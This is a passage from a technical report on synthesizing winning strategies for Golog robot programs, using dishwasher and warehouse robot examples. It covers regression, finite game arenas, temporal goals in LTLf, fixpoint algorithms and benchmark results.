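The guards depend on facts that change as the robot acts. Regression translates a question about what holds after an action into a question about what held before it. Suppose we want to know whether any dish is dirty after load(d, r). By the successor state axiom, a dish is dirty in a room after this action exactly when it was dirty there before and is not d in r. We can therefore replace the formula ∃x,y. DirtyDish(x, y) with

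> ∃x,y. DirtyDish(x, y) ∧ ¬(x = d ∧ y = r)

and evaluate it before the loading. If the previous action was addDish(d, r), we replace DirtyDish(x, y) again, this time with DirtyDish(x, y) ∨ (x = d ∧ y = r). The result simplifies to the same formula as before. Continuing back through the whole history leaves a question about the initial situation, which the initial axioms describe.

Doing this one action at a time still takes longer for longer histories. In their 2016 paper, Zarrieß and Claßen avoid this by combining the effects of an entire history into one set. An effect consists of a fluent, a sign for "becomes true" or "becomes false", and a formula that describes the objects concerned. For load(d, r) the effects are:

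> ⟨OnRobot⁺, x = d⟩ and ⟨DirtyDish⁻, x = d ∧ y = r⟩

To regress a formula through a set of effects, one replaces each fluent F in it with "F held before and no negative effect applies, or a positive effect applies". If effects E₁ follow effects E₀, one combines them in three steps:

- Regress the formulas in E₁ through E₀, because they refer to the world as it was after E₀.
- Keep the positive effects in E₀, except for objects to which a negative effect in E₁ applies.
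- Keep the negative effects in E₀. If E₁ makes the same fact true again, its positive effect takes precedence.

Zarrieß and Claßen prove that regressing through the combined set gives the same answer as regressing through E₁ and then E₀. A history of any length therefore reduces to a single set of effects. For example, driving to r and back a thousand times gives the same set as doing it once, and that set records that the robot is at the kitchen and nowhere else.

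This produces a finite game only if there are finitely many such sets. In the example with the counter, there are infinitely many, because each inc requires a new formula. After one inc, the effect on C applies to the object one step beyond the counter's initial position, and after two, to the object two steps beyond. Acyclicity prevents this because the formula for an effect on F contains only fluents further along the arrows. Fluents at the end of the arrows have only finitely many possible effects, so there are only finitely many ways to rewrite the formulas one level above them, and the same argument applies at each higher level.

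### Grouping worlds into types

After regression, every later fact depends only on the initial situation and the accumulated effects. Two worlds are therefore interchangeable if every formula that can come up has the same truth value in both. Comparing truth values only at the start is not enough, as an example from the 2014 paper by Zarrieß and Claßen shows. An object b is on a table, and the program's only action removes b. The relevant formulas are "b is on the table" and "something is on the table".

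| World | At the start | After removing b |
|---|---|---|
| only b is on the table | both formulas true | both formulas false |
| b and at least one other object are on the table | both formulas true | "something is on the table" still true |

The type of a world records, for every relevant formula and every possible set of effects, whether the formula would be true after those effects. The relevant formulas come from the initial axioms, the context conditions, the guards, the termination conditions and the specification. There are finitely many relevant formulas and sets of effects, so there are finitely many types. The two worlds in the table have different types, but a world with one other object on the table has the same type as a world with a million others.

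Some combinations of answers describe no possible world. For example, b cannot be on the table while nothing is on the table. Discarding such combinations requires checking whether a finite set of formulas is satisfiable, and an algorithm can always do this for formulas in C².

### The first states of the dishwasher game

Hofmann and Claßen combine these parts into a game arena, a graph in which each move belongs either to the robot or to the environment. Each state consists of

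> (type, effects so far, remaining goals, remaining program)

An action leads from one state to another if the program graph has an edge for it and, given the type, its guard is true after the effects so far. The new state has the same type, since a type describes the world from the start, but the other three parts may change. The remaining goals are the parts of the temporal specification that a run still has to fulfil. In this example, whether a run fulfils them depends only on whether a dirty dish is in the room when it ends.

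The three ways in which this small world can begin (the dish is new, dirty in r, or already on the robot) have different types, so there are three initial states. These are the first six states for the type in which the dish is new:

| State | Effects so far | Node | Next states | May the program end? | Is the room free of dirty dishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Start | goto(r): 2; addDish(d, r): 3 | yes | yes |
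| 2 | robot at r | Room | goto(kitchen): 4; addDish(d, r): 5 | no | yes |
| 3 | d dirty in r and no longer new | Start | goto(r): 5 | yes | no |
| 4 | robot at kitchen | Start | goto(r): 2; addDish(d, r): 6 | yes | yes |
| 5 | robot at r; d dirty in r and no longer new | Room | load(d, r): 7 | no | no |
| 6 | robot at kitchen; d dirty in r and no longer new | Start | goto(r): 5 | yes | no |

The endless trips to an empty room become a loop between states 2 and 4. In states 3 and 6, the program may end while a dirty dish is in r, so the strategy must send the robot to r. In state 7, the robot is in r with the dish loaded. Four more states follow as it brings the dish back, unloads it, and makes further trips, which gives eleven states for the new dish. The same steps give seven states for a dish that starts dirty and four for one that starts on the robot. The total is 22 states and 25 edges,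 as Hofmann and Claßen report from their implementation.

The implementation computes types only as needed, starting with states whose types contain little more than the initial axioms. When it needs the truth value of a formula that a type leaves open, such as whether d is on the robot, it splits the state into one copy in which the formula is true and one in which it is false. A theorem prover discards inconsistent copies. When no split is needed, the implementation follows the available actions to new states. It stops when nothing changes any more.

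Hofmann and Claßen prove that the arena has a terminating, winning strategy exactly when the original program has a terminating strategy that satisfies the specification in every world.

### Boxes with unknown contents

The dishwasher could mislead a reader into thinking that the arena is finite because there are few objects. In the warehouse, it is finite even though there is no limit on how many objects a box contains. Suppose the robot drops b₁, which has no bubble wrap in it, and we ask whether anything in b₁ is now broken. Nothing was broken at the start, so regression turns this into

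> ∃x. In(x, b₁) ∧ Fragile(x)

which means that b₁ contained something fragile at the start. A world with one glass in b₁ and a world with a million glasses give the same answer, and they have the same type if they agree on the other relevant formulas.

Effects can also cover all the contents at once. Suppose the robot adds bubble wrap to b₁, takes the box and moves from s₁ to s₂. In this theory, adding bubble wrap puts every object that counts as wrap into the box. After regression, a single effect on At describes everything that the robot has brought to s₂:

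> x = b₁ ∨ In(x, b₁) ∨ Wrap(x)

These are the box, whatever was in it at the start, and the wrap. The formula is the same length no matter how many objects there are.

This works because the program refers to the contents only as a group. It names each box and shelf, so every extra box adds actions and enlarges the game. The robot cannot take one particular glass out of a box unless the program names that glass.

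### Limiting how many objects matter at once

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2016) instead requires a fixed limit on the number of objects, or combinations of objects, for which each fluent is true in any one situation. The world may still contain infinitely many objects, and different ones may matter at different times. For example, a café robot may serve an endless stream of customers, with never more than ten in the café at once. What the robot should do next depends on how those customers relate to one another, not on who they are. An algorithm can therefore treat two situations as the same if renaming the customers turns one into the other, which leaves only finitely many distinct situations.

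The limit blocks both constructions that led to undecidability. The Turing machine needs Visited to become true for more and more objects, and the counter needs Adj to be true for infinitely many pairs from the beginning. But a box with an unlimited number of glasses also exceeds the limit, so bounded theories cannot replace acyclic ones in the warehouse. Zarrieß and Claßen also point out that no algorithm can determine in general whether a theory is bounded, whereas anyone can check for acyclicity by reading the axioms.

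### Merging situations with the same facts

If there are finitely many objects and each has a name, one can list every fact that might be true, such as "d is dirty in r", and treat each as a proposition. In this propositional setting, De Giacomo and colleagues merge all situations in which the same facts are true. With F facts, there are at most 2^F merged states, however long the histories are. Combining these states with the program graph gives a finite arena.

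Merging situations can easily go wrong. Suppose a model recorded only that some dish is dirty, merging situations where it is in r₁ with those where it is in r₂. The merged state would allow the robot to load the dish in r₁ because some of the original situations do, so the strategy "go to r₁ and load it" would appear to succeed wherever the dish was. In the coffee example, leaving the door counters out of the merged states would cause the opposite mistake, removing the robot's successful strategy from the model.

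De Giacomo and colleagues rule out both mistakes by proving that their merging is a bisimulation. A situation and its merged state agree on all facts, and any step possible from one is possible from the other and leads to another matching pair. This holds because, under the axioms, whether an action is possible and what it changes depend only on the facts that hold when it happens. Two situations with the same facts therefore continue to have the same facts for as long as they go through the same actions and reactions.

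The proof then extends the matching to pairs of a situation and a remaining program, excluding pairs where the program can neither continue nor finish. A strategy wins in the infinite game exactly when the matching strategy wins in the finite one. Zarrieß and Claßen (2014) prove a similar bisimulation for states that consist of a type, accumulated effects and a remaining program.

Merging by facts can produce fewer states than types and effects do. States 1 and 4 in the dishwasher table differ only in that, in state 4, the robot has left the kitchen and returned. No formula can distinguish them, so merging by facts makes them one state. Doing this throughout the one-dish example, including across the three possible starts, reduces the 22 states to nine.

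However, the model must list every object and every initial fact. A propositional model of a warehouse could not include a box with an unknown number of glasses, and the boxes in De Giacomo and colleagues' version have no contents at all.

| Approach | What it requires | Any number of unnamed glasses in a box? | An endless stream of customers, served individually? | Can one check the requirement? |
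|---|---|---|---|---|
| types and effects | C² formulas, acyclic axioms, ground actions | yes | no | yes |
| bounded theories | a limit on how many objects each fluent is true for at once | no | yes | not in general |
| propositional theories | a finite list of facts and a known start | no | no | yes |

For first-order theories outside these classes, De Giacomo and colleagues label each node of the program graph with a formula describing the situations from which the robot can force success. They refine these formulas by repeated regression until the formulas stop changing. If the procedure stops, its answer is correct, but for some theories it never stops.

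## How is a winning strategy computed?

The finite arena contains every move that the robot and the environment can make, but it does not specify which moves the robot should choose. To choose them, an algorithm must track which parts of the temporal specification remain to be satisfied in each state. It can then work backwards from the states where the robot may safely stop.

### Keeping track of the temporal goal

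A formula such as "stay out of r₁ until d₁ lies dirty there" concerns a whole run, while a state of the arena covers a single moment. Hofmann and Claßen therefore rewrite the specification in neXt Normal Form (XNF), which separates what must hold now from what must hold from the next state on. For "until", the rule is

> φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

Either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole formula has to hold again from the next state. Applying the rule a second time, to the formula inside the X, covers two steps:

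> φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))))

One example is the formula ¬At(r₁) U DirtyDish(d₁, r₁), which requires the robot to stay out of r₁ until the dirty dish d₁ is there. The robot starts in the kitchen, and d₁ is new. The robot drives to r₂, and then someone leaves d₁ in r₁.

| State | ¬At(r₁) | DirtyDish(d₁, r₁) | What the rest of the run must fulfil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: initial | true | false | the same formula |
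| 1: after goto(r₂) | true | false | the same formula |
| 2: after addDish(d₁, r₁) | true | true | nothing more |

If the robot drives to r₁ in the second step instead, both conditions are false and no continuation can fulfil the formula. The implementation builds no states beyond such a point.

The method also has to take account of where a run ends, because the last state has no next state. Hofmann and Claßen add a proposition, Tail, which is true only in the last state. The rule for "always" then becomes

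> G φ = φ ∧ (Tail ∨ X G φ)

Often there are several ways to make the rewritten formula true, and the arena has to remember all of them. The dishwasher specification is F G p, where p means that no room contains a dirty dish. In a state where p is true, a run can still fulfil the specification in three ways:

- it ends here;
- it continues, and p stays true until the end;
- it continues, and p becomes permanently true at some later point.

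In a state where p is false, only the third way is open. If someone leaves a dish while the second and third are both open, the second fails and the third stays open. Each state stores all the open ways because the right one depends on what the visitors do, which the robot cannot know in advance.

To find the alternatives, Hofmann and Claßen treat each formula that begins with X as a simple proposition. A contradiction can therefore go undetected for one step. For example, X q ∧ X ¬q looks satisfiable because X q and X ¬q count as unrelated propositions. In the next state, q and ¬q must both be true, which is impossible, so the alternative disappears.

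A state is accepting if its alternatives include "the run ends here", which means that stopping there would satisfy the specification. It is final if the program may end there. A successful run must stop in a state that is both accepting and final.

### Working backwards

In the simplest kind of game, the robot only has to reach one of a set of target states, which ends the run. *Multi-Property Synthesis* gives the standard solution. The winning region starts as the set of targets. In each round, the algorithm adds every state in which the robot has a move that leads into the region however the environment responds. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing, which happens after at most as many rounds as there are states. A careful implementation processes each edge only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph.

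When a state joins the region, the algorithm also records the move that justified adding it, and these moves form the strategy. Chatterjee and Henzinger (2011), in *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*, define a state's rank as the number of the round in which it joins. Every recorded move leads to a state of lower rank, so the robot cannot loop, and it needs to know only the current state to choose its move. From any state that never joins, the environment can keep the robot out of the region forever, so a failed computation proves that no strategy exists.

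In Hofmann and Claßen's model the robot and the environment do not take turns, so the rule for adding a state is a little different. A state joins the region in either of two cases:

- the environment can act there, and each of its actions leads into the region; or
- the environment cannot act there, and some action of the robot leads into the region.

A small version of the dishwasher game, with one room, r, and one dish, d, illustrates the rule. The robot is either in the kitchen or in r, and the dish is new, dirty in r, on the robot, or cleaned, so there are eight states. No program restricts the robot, so it may drive to the other place, load, or unload whenever the preconditions allow, and the run may end in any state. The goal is again that no dirty dish is in the room at the end.

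The computation starts from the four states in which the dish is on the robot or cleaned. In these states, the goal is satisfied and nobody can use the dish again, so the robot can safely stop.

| Robot | Dish | What people can do | Joins in round | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | on the robot | nothing | 0 | rest |
| r | on the robot | nothing | 0 | rest |
| kitchen | cleaned | nothing | 0 | rest |
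| r | cleaned | nothing | 0 | rest |
| r | dirty in r | nothing | 1 | load(d, r) |
| kitchen | dirty in r | nothing | 2 | goto(r) |
| r | new | addDish(d, r) | 2 | rest |
| kitchen | new | addDish(d, r) | 3 | rest |

Round 1 adds only the state where the robot and the dirty dish are both in r, because loading the dish leads into the region. Round 2 adds two states. In one, the robot is in the kitchen and can drive to the state added in round 1. In the other, the robot is in r and the dish is new, and people can only leave the dish in front of the robot, which leads to that same state. Round 3 adds the last state, because when people leave the dish with the robot in the kitchen, they reach a state from round 2. The region grows from 4 states to 5, 7 and then 8, so the robot can win from every state.

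The last column gives the strategy. The robot rests while the dish is new, and once someone leaves it in r, the robot goes there and loads it. It never unloads the dish, because the goal doesn't require it.

### Which states are safe to stop in?

The starting set was obvious in the eight-state game, but it is generally hard to tell which states belong in the set. A final, accepting state can still be a bad place to stop, because the environment may continue from there.

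Suppose visitors can take a cleaned dish and leave it dirty in a storeroom that the robot cannot enter, but cannot take a dish from the robot's tray. When the dish d is clean in the kitchen, the goal is fulfilled, but a visitor can still undo it permanently. The robot can prevent this by keeping d on its tray. If the computation started from all final and accepting states, it would wrongly count the state where d is clean in the kitchen as a success.

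Starting only from goal states where the environment cannot act would miss some winning strategies. Suppose there is no storeroom, visitors can reuse a cleaned dish, and the goal also requires the robot's tray to be empty at the end. The goal is then met only when the dish is clean, but someone can always use a clean dish again, so the starting set would be empty. The robot can still win by washing the dish after every use, assuming people eventually stop using it.

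Hofmann and Claßen's Algorithm 1 deals with both cases by guessing:

1. Choose a set H of states that are final and accepting.
2. Take H as the starting region and enlarge it by the backward rule, recording the strategy.
3. Test H itself. A state in H passes if the environment cannot act there, or if all its actions lead into the enlarged region.
4. If every state in H passes and every initial state has joined the region, return the strategy. Otherwise, try another H.

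In the storeroom example, any guess that includes the states with the cleaned dish fails the test, and a guess with only the dish on the robot passes. In the example with the reusable dish, the guess H consists of the two states where the dish is clean. The backward rule adds the states where the dish is on the robot or dirty, so anyone who dirties the dish again only moves the game to another state in the region. The states in H depend on one another to pass the test. Such circularity was a mistake for the coffee robot that pressed a button for ever, but it is harmless here because the robot has fulfilled its goal and is resting each time it returns to H.

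The algorithm's main weakness is the number of possible guesses. If k states are final and accepting, there are 2ᵏ possible sets. The 22-state arena for one room and one dish has eight such states, which gives 256 sets. With 40 such states, there would be more than a trillion. A correct first guess avoids most of the work, but if no strategy exists, the algorithm has to try every set.

### What the theorem covers

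Hofmann and Claßen prove that Algorithm 1 always terminates and that it returns a winning and terminating strategy if one exists. Together with their proof that the arena matches the program, this makes the method sound and complete. Any strategy it returns works in every world that agrees with the action theory, and if it returns none, the robot cannot guarantee the specification. Both results apply only to theories and programs restricted to C² formulas, acyclic axioms and ground actions.

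As printed, though, the algorithm can return a wrong strategy. Suppose d₁ lies dirty in r, d₂ is new, and the robot is in the kitchen. The program may end here, but the goal is not fulfilled, so the robot has to act. The backward rule covers only what people can do, which is to leave d₂ in r as well. Once the state with two dirty dishes is in the region, the current state can be added too. The algorithm then records only those actions whose results are already in the region. If the state reached by driving to r has not been added yet, the recorded strategy contains no action for the robot, and the run can end with d₁ still dirty. This depends on the order in which the algorithm processes states, which the pseudocode does not specify.

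The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that an earlier line of the algorithm excludes every state that is final but not accepting. That line excludes only those in which the robot has no actions. To fix this, the algorithm should admit a final but non-accepting state only when at least one of the robot's own actions leads into the region. It should also record the actions before it adds the state, since otherwise an action that changes nothing would count as progress. With these two changes, the theorem holds.

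The theorem also depends on how Hofmann and Claßen define a strategy. At a point where the program is not allowed to end, a strategy can include the environment's actions and none of the robot's. The definition then assumes that the environment will act, so a robot that waits in r for someone to leave a dish can count as successful even though it is possible that nobody will come.

### Replacing the guesses

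No guessing is actually necessary. An algorithm can begin with the largest candidate, the set of all final and accepting states, and shrink it:

1. Compute the winning region from the current set H by the backward rule.
2. Remove from H every state in which some environment action leads out of the region.
3. Repeat until H no longer changes.

In the storeroom example, the first pass removes the two states with the cleaned dish, and the second removes nothing.

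This procedure never discards a state that belongs to a correct guess. Suppose a guess H* passes the test in Algorithm 1. At the start, H contains H*, so the region computed from H contains the region computed from H*. Every environment action from a state in H* therefore leads to a state in the larger region, and no state in H* is removed. The same argument applies in every later pass. When the procedure stops, H passes the test, and its region contains the region computed from any correct guess. The robot can win exactly when H's region contains all the initial states.

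Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so k candidates need at most k + 1 passes. The 22-state arena needs at most nine passes, compared with up to 256 guesses.

The procedure is a nested fixpoint that computes a growing region inside a shrinking set. It is a standard way to solve Büchi games, in which a player has to visit a given set of states infinitely often. *Rabin Games Revisited* (Di Stasio and Vardi, 2026) describes a variant that closely fits the dishwasher robot, in which a player wins by either reaching a set F once or visiting a set B infinitely often. Here, F would contain the safe stopping places where the environment cannot act, and B would contain the safe stopping places where it can. Di Stasio and Vardi bound the running time by the number of states times the size of the game. For Büchi games with n states and m edges, Chatterjee and Henzinger reduced the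 classical bound of n × m to n², which helps when states have many outgoing edges. Arenas like the dishwasher's have little more than one edge per state, so the classical method is good enough.

In De Giacomo and colleagues' model, the robot ends the run itself, so this problem does not arise. Every state in which the program may end is then a safe target, and the simple backward computation is enough.

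### Computing with formulas instead of states

All of this requires a finite arena. For first-order theories that do not have one, De Giacomo and colleagues label each node of the program graph with a formula and apply the same backward computation to these formulas. Each formula describes the situations in which the robot can force the rest of the program to end successfully.

At first, every label is "false". In each round, the procedure replaces the label of a node δ by a formula with two parts, joined by "or":

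> δ may end now, **or**
>
> for some edge from δ to δ′ with action a: ∃x. guard(x) ∧ ∀e. Regress(label of δ′, a(x, e))

The second part means that the robot can choose an action and objects x for it such that, after every possible reaction e, the label of the next node is true. Regress denotes regression through that action and reaction. The published formula connects the guard to the rest with "if … then", which would make the formula true wherever the guard fails, but the accompanying explanation requires "and". The procedure stops when a round produces labels logically equivalent to the old ones.

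Consider a robot that stands in a room and runs the program "while some dish is dirty, pick a dirty dish and load it". Loading always succeeds, so the environment has no real choice. The label of the first node develops as follows:

| Round | The robot can force success if … |
|---|---|
| 0 | false |
| 1 | no dish is dirty |
| 2 | at most one dish is dirty |
| 3 | at most two dishes are dirty |

Each label is correct for the situations it covers, and each is weaker than the one before. The theory allows infinitely many objects, so there is always a possible situation with one more dirty dish than the current label covers. The labels therefore never stop changing, and the procedure never terminates.

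De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if the procedure stops, the robot can force the program to succeed exactly when the label of the first node follows from the axioms for the initial situation. A completed run therefore gives a reliable answer, whether positive or negative. An unfinished run can also give a positive answer, because every intermediate label describes only situations where the robot can succeed. For example, if the axioms state that exactly two dishes are dirty, the label from round 3 is enough to show that the robot can finish. The procedure as printed would still continue, because it compares labels without using the initial axioms.

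They list three ways to guarantee that the procedure stops: propositional theories, bounded theories, or a decidable fragment of first-order logic. In the propositional case, it stops because finitely many facts allow only finitely many formulas that differ in meaning, and the labels can only become weaker. A decidable fragment is not enough on its own, however. Every label in the table can be written in C², a decidable fragment with counting, so an algorithm can compare any two of them. The sequence still never ends, because the pick ranges over all objects. Hofmann and Claßen rule out such a pick by requiring ground actions.

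### How a short formula can produce an enormous game

The labelling procedure works from the program alone, so it avoids the extra computation that a temporal formula requires. The usual method for LTLf synthesis first translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and is always in exactly one of finitely many internal states. The automaton accepts the runs that satisfy the formula, and the robot has to steer it into an accepting state. Solving this game takes time linear in the size of the game, but the automaton can have around 2^(2^n) states for a formula of length n, which is doubly exponential.

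Both exponentials appear in the size of Hofmann and Claßen's arena. Each alternative for the rest of the run is a set of formulas, taken from the parts of the specification, that the run must still fulfil. With n parts, there are up to 2^n such sets. A state of the arena stores all the alternatives that are still open, so it contains a set of these sets, and there can be 2^(2^n) different sets of alternatives. An automaton that could guess the right alternative would need only the first exponential, but a robot cannot rely on such a guess because the environment may act to make it wrong.

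Some formulas really do need this much memory. Suppose couriers enter codes of n binary digits at a warehouse door, one digit per step. The specification requires that the final code matches one entered earlier. Let Start be true just before each ordinary code, Last just before the final one, and One whenever the current digit is 1. Writing Xⁱ for "i steps later", the specification is

> F(Start ∧ F Last ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ)

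where Cᵢ requires the i-th digits of the two codes to agree:

> Cᵢ = (Xⁱ One ∧ G(Last → Xⁱ One)) ∨ (Xⁱ ¬One ∧ G(Last → Xⁱ ¬One))

Written out in full, the formula is roughly n² long. Before the final code arrives, the automaton's state must record exactly which codes have appeared. Any two different sets of codes differ in at least one code, so if both sets led to the same state, the automaton would give the wrong answer for one of them when that code came last. There are 2ⁿ codes, so there are 2^(2^n) sets to distinguish. That is 256 sets for three digits, more than four billion for five, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six.

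No algorithm can solve every instance of LTLf synthesis in single exponential time. De Giacomo and Vardi proved in 2015 that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

Many formulas are much easier than the worst case, and recent methods try to exploit this. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes formula progression, which rewrites the specification after each step, much as XNF does. It builds only the automaton states reachable from the original formula, although there may still be doubly exponentially many. A rewritten formula may be exponentially longer than the original, but *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which deals with goals that arrive while the robot is already acting, proves that the rewritten formula's smallest automaton is no larger than the original's.

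Practical specifications are often long lists of short requirements, and *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes use of this. One established approach builds and simplifies a small automaton for each requirement, then combines them before solving the game. Another builds the automaton step by step while solving the game, so it can leave out parts that do not matter. Neither is always faster. Li and colleagues combine the requirements while solving the game, and their program solved a notable number of problems that other solvers could not.

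For the dishwasher robot, the temporal formula adds almost nothing to the size of the game. An automaton for F G p needs only two states, one for "no room has a dirty dish now" and one for "some room has one", however many rooms and dishes there are.

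## Why does the game grow so fast when objects are added?

Since the temporal goal adds so little, the size of the dishwasher robot's game comes almost entirely from the world it works in. A simple count gives a first estimate. It is not in Hofmann and Claßen's paper, but it follows from their description of the domain. With R rooms, the robot can be in R + 1 places, including the kitchen. Each dish can be new, on the robot, cleaned, or dirty in one of the R rooms, which makes R + 3 possibilities. D dishes therefore give

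> (R + 1) × (R + 3)^D

physical arrangements. One room and one dish give 8, the same eight states as in the small game solved above. One room and two dishes give 32. Ten rooms and ten dishes give 11 × 13¹⁰, or about 1.5 trillion. At one second per arrangement, it would take about 48,000 years to go through them.

In this formula, D is an exponent and R appears only in the base. With ten rooms and ten dishes, adding another room multiplies the count by about 2.3, and adding another dish instead multiplies it by 13.

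With ten rooms and ten dishes, the model has 131 facts: 11 about where the robot is, 10 about which dishes it carries, 10 about which dishes are new, and 100 about which dish is dirty in which room. These facts have 2¹³¹ combinations of truth values, or about 2.7 × 10³⁹. Nearly all of them are impossible, because they put the robot in several places at once or one dish in several rooms. That still leaves about 1.5 trillion possible arrangements, which can be numbered with 41 binary digits. The arena that Hofmann and Claßen's method builds has more states than there are arrangements.

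### What Hofmann and Claßen measured

Hofmann and Claßen implemented their method in vergo, a Golog interpreter written in Prolog, which passes logical questions to the theorem prover E. They ran it on a 2.6 GHz Intel Core i5-7300U laptop processor with 8 GB of memory. The time limit was 120 minutes for the dishwasher robot and 240 minutes for the warehouse robot. A dash in the tables means there was no result. The numbers of physical arrangements and the seconds per node were calculated for this report from the formula and their figures.

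| Rooms | Dishes | Physical arrangements | Arena nodes | Arena edges | Strategy nodes | Strategy edges | Seconds | Seconds per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 22 | 25 | 16 | 19 | 2.6 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 150 | 203 | 128 | 176 | 155.4 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 3 | 128 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 109 | 168 | 87 | 110 | 69.0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 75 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
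| 3 | 1 | 24 | 483 | 857 | 413 | 543 | 1,885.7 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 144 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The version with two rooms and two dishes, which Hofmann and Claßen print as their example program, is among those that did not finish.

The warehouse has two shelves in every run, and only the number of boxes changes.

| Boxes | Arena nodes | Arena edges | Strategy nodes | Strategy edges | Seconds | Seconds per node |
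|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 162 | 46 | 58 | 11.8 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 7,584 | 7,830 | 2,038 | 2,647 | 13,328.9 | 1.76 |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

In both tables, the running time grows much faster than the arena. Adding a second dish makes the arena about 7 times larger and the run 60 times longer. Adding a second box makes the arena 47 times larger and the run about 1,100 times longer, bringing it to three hours and 42 minutes.

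### From 24 arrangements to 483 nodes

With three rooms and one dish, there are 24 physical arrangements, but the game arena has 483 nodes. Hofmann and Claßen publish only the totals, but the arena is regular enough to reconstruct by hand from their axioms and program. This reconstruction exactly matches the published node and edge counts for all four dishwasher runs that finished.

Part of the excess arises because a state records some history as well as the current arrangement. With one room and one dish, the single arrangement in which the robot is in the kitchen and the dish has been cleaned accounts for 6 of the 22 nodes. The dish may have started out new, dirty or on the robot, and each starting point has its own type. In each case, the robot may or may not yet have made the visit to the room that the program requires after unloading.

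The game has still more states because it distinguishes them by their accumulated effects. A cleaned dish that someone had left in r₁ has different accumulated effects from one left in r₂, although nothing that happens later depends on the difference.

With two or more rooms, this reconstruction gives the right numbers only if the arena also records which rooms the robot has already visited. The published definition does not require this, because after any drive the single effect "the robot is no longer anywhere else" is enough. The extra states therefore seem to come from how the implementation stores effects.

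The last group of states comes from a missing axiom. The initial axioms rule out a dirty dish being on the robot, but they don't limit it to one room, so the theory allows worlds in which the same dish is dirty in both r₁ and r₂ at the start. In these worlds, the robot loads the dish in r₁, unloads it in the kitchen, and then has to fetch it again from r₂. The method has to find a strategy for these worlds too.

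| Rooms, with one dish | Physical arrangements | With program position, starting facts and effects on the dish | With rooms already visited | With a dish in several rooms at once (the published arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 49 | 87 | 109 |
| 3 | 24 | 83 | 281 | 483 |

With three rooms, 202 of the 483 nodes belong to impossible worlds. No axiom says that each dish is dirty in at most one room, so with R rooms each dish can start in 2^R + 1 ways, although only R + 2 are physically possible. With ten rooms, that is 1,025 ways instead of 12. A modeller could exclude the impossible ones by adding this axiom, which C² can express.

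The temporal goal adds no states here, but other specifications would. If the robot at some point had to carry both dishes at once, every arrangement with two clean dishes would become two states, one where the robot had already done this and one where it had not.

For one room and D dishes, the same reconstruction gives a formula for the number of nodes:

> 7^D + 3 × 6^D + 5^D − 2 × 4^D

This gives 22 nodes for one dish and 150 for two, matching the published figures. For many dishes, the first term dominates, so each further dish multiplies the size of the arena by about 7 and the number of physical arrangements by 4. Ten dishes would give about 472 million nodes for 2.1 million arrangements.

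### How many types could there be?

The dishwasher has few types because its initial axioms determine almost every fact. The general bound on the number of types is enormous. Zarrieß (2018) derives it in *Verification of Golog Programs over Description Logic Actions* for local-effect theories, in which an action changes only facts about the objects it names.

Suppose there are c relevant formulas and e possible effects. Any subset of the effects might have accumulated at some point, so there are 2^e sets of effects. A type gives a yes-or-no answer for each pair of a formula and a set of effects, which makes c × 2^e answers, and so there are at most

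> 2^(c × 2^e)

types. Because c is smaller than 2^c, the exponent is smaller than 2^(c + e). Writing n for c + e, this gives Zarrieß's bound of 2^(2^n) types. A state also contains a set of effects and a remaining program, so the whole graph has at most

> 2^(2^n) × 2^n × 2^|δ|

states, where |δ| is the length of the program. Only the first factor is doubly exponential. Once the type is fixed, the number of states is at most exponential.

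The bound can be far above the actual number of types, even in the smallest dishwasher example. With one room and one dish, there are eight possible effects: the robot is at r, at the kitchen, or no longer anywhere else; the dish gets onto the robot or off it; the dish becomes dirty in r or stops being dirty there; and the dish stops being new. These effects have 256 subsets, so a single formula would have 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible lists of answers, but only three types are consistent with the initial axioms.

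Zarrieß's decision procedure lists all candidate types and discards those that no possible world matches. The procedure proves that the problem is decidable, but it can't be run in practice. Hofmann and Claßen's implementation avoids the full list by splitting types only when it needs the answer to a question. For the smallest dishwasher example, two questions are enough: whether the dish is on the robot and, if not, whether it is dirty in r.

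In the warehouse, splitting on demand also avoids some splits. Whether a box contains anything fragile matters only if the robot drops it without bubble wrap, so if no run reached such a drop, the implementation would never need to separate worlds with fragile contents from worlds without them. But once it has to make that distinction, it copies all the states and transitions concerned, including those where the distinction makes no difference. With q such distinctions there can still be 2^q types, and every new box adds distinctions about its own contents.

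The warehouse is also outside the class for which Zarrieß derives the bound, because moving a box moves everything in it. For such theories, Zarrieß and Claßen build the set of possible effects level by level along the arrows of the dependency graph. An effect at one level can take a different form for every set of effects at the level below. A positive effect can also lose some of its objects to later negative effects, and these may in turn take many forms. With e effects at the lowest level and k negative effect descriptors at the next, each positive descriptor there can produce up to

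> 2^e × 2^(k × 2^e)

effects. For e = 5 and k = 1, this is about 137 billion. The warehouse has a chain of two arrows, from At to In and from In to Wrap, so the construction has to go up two levels. The real arena for two boxes has 7,584 nodes, so these bounds say very little about the cost of a particular problem.

Zarrieß shows that this worst case does occur, even for some short programs, when theories are written in description logics, which are decidable fragments of first-order logic. In his construction, a program has n variables and m objects. It picks an object for each variable, checks a list of rules for that choice, clears the variables and starts again. The program needs only about n × m actions but goes through mⁿ combinations. Zarrieß uses this program to translate a 2EXPTIME-complete problem into a verification problem, so no algorithm can solve every verification problem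 of this kind in single exponential time.

### Why dishes cost more than rooms

Adding a second dish to the smallest example produces 150 nodes, while adding a second room produces 109. Hofmann and Claßen attribute the difference to the program, which has more choices of dishes than of rooms and makes the dish choices inside inner loops. The robot picks a room once per round, but it picks a dish every time it loads or unloads one.

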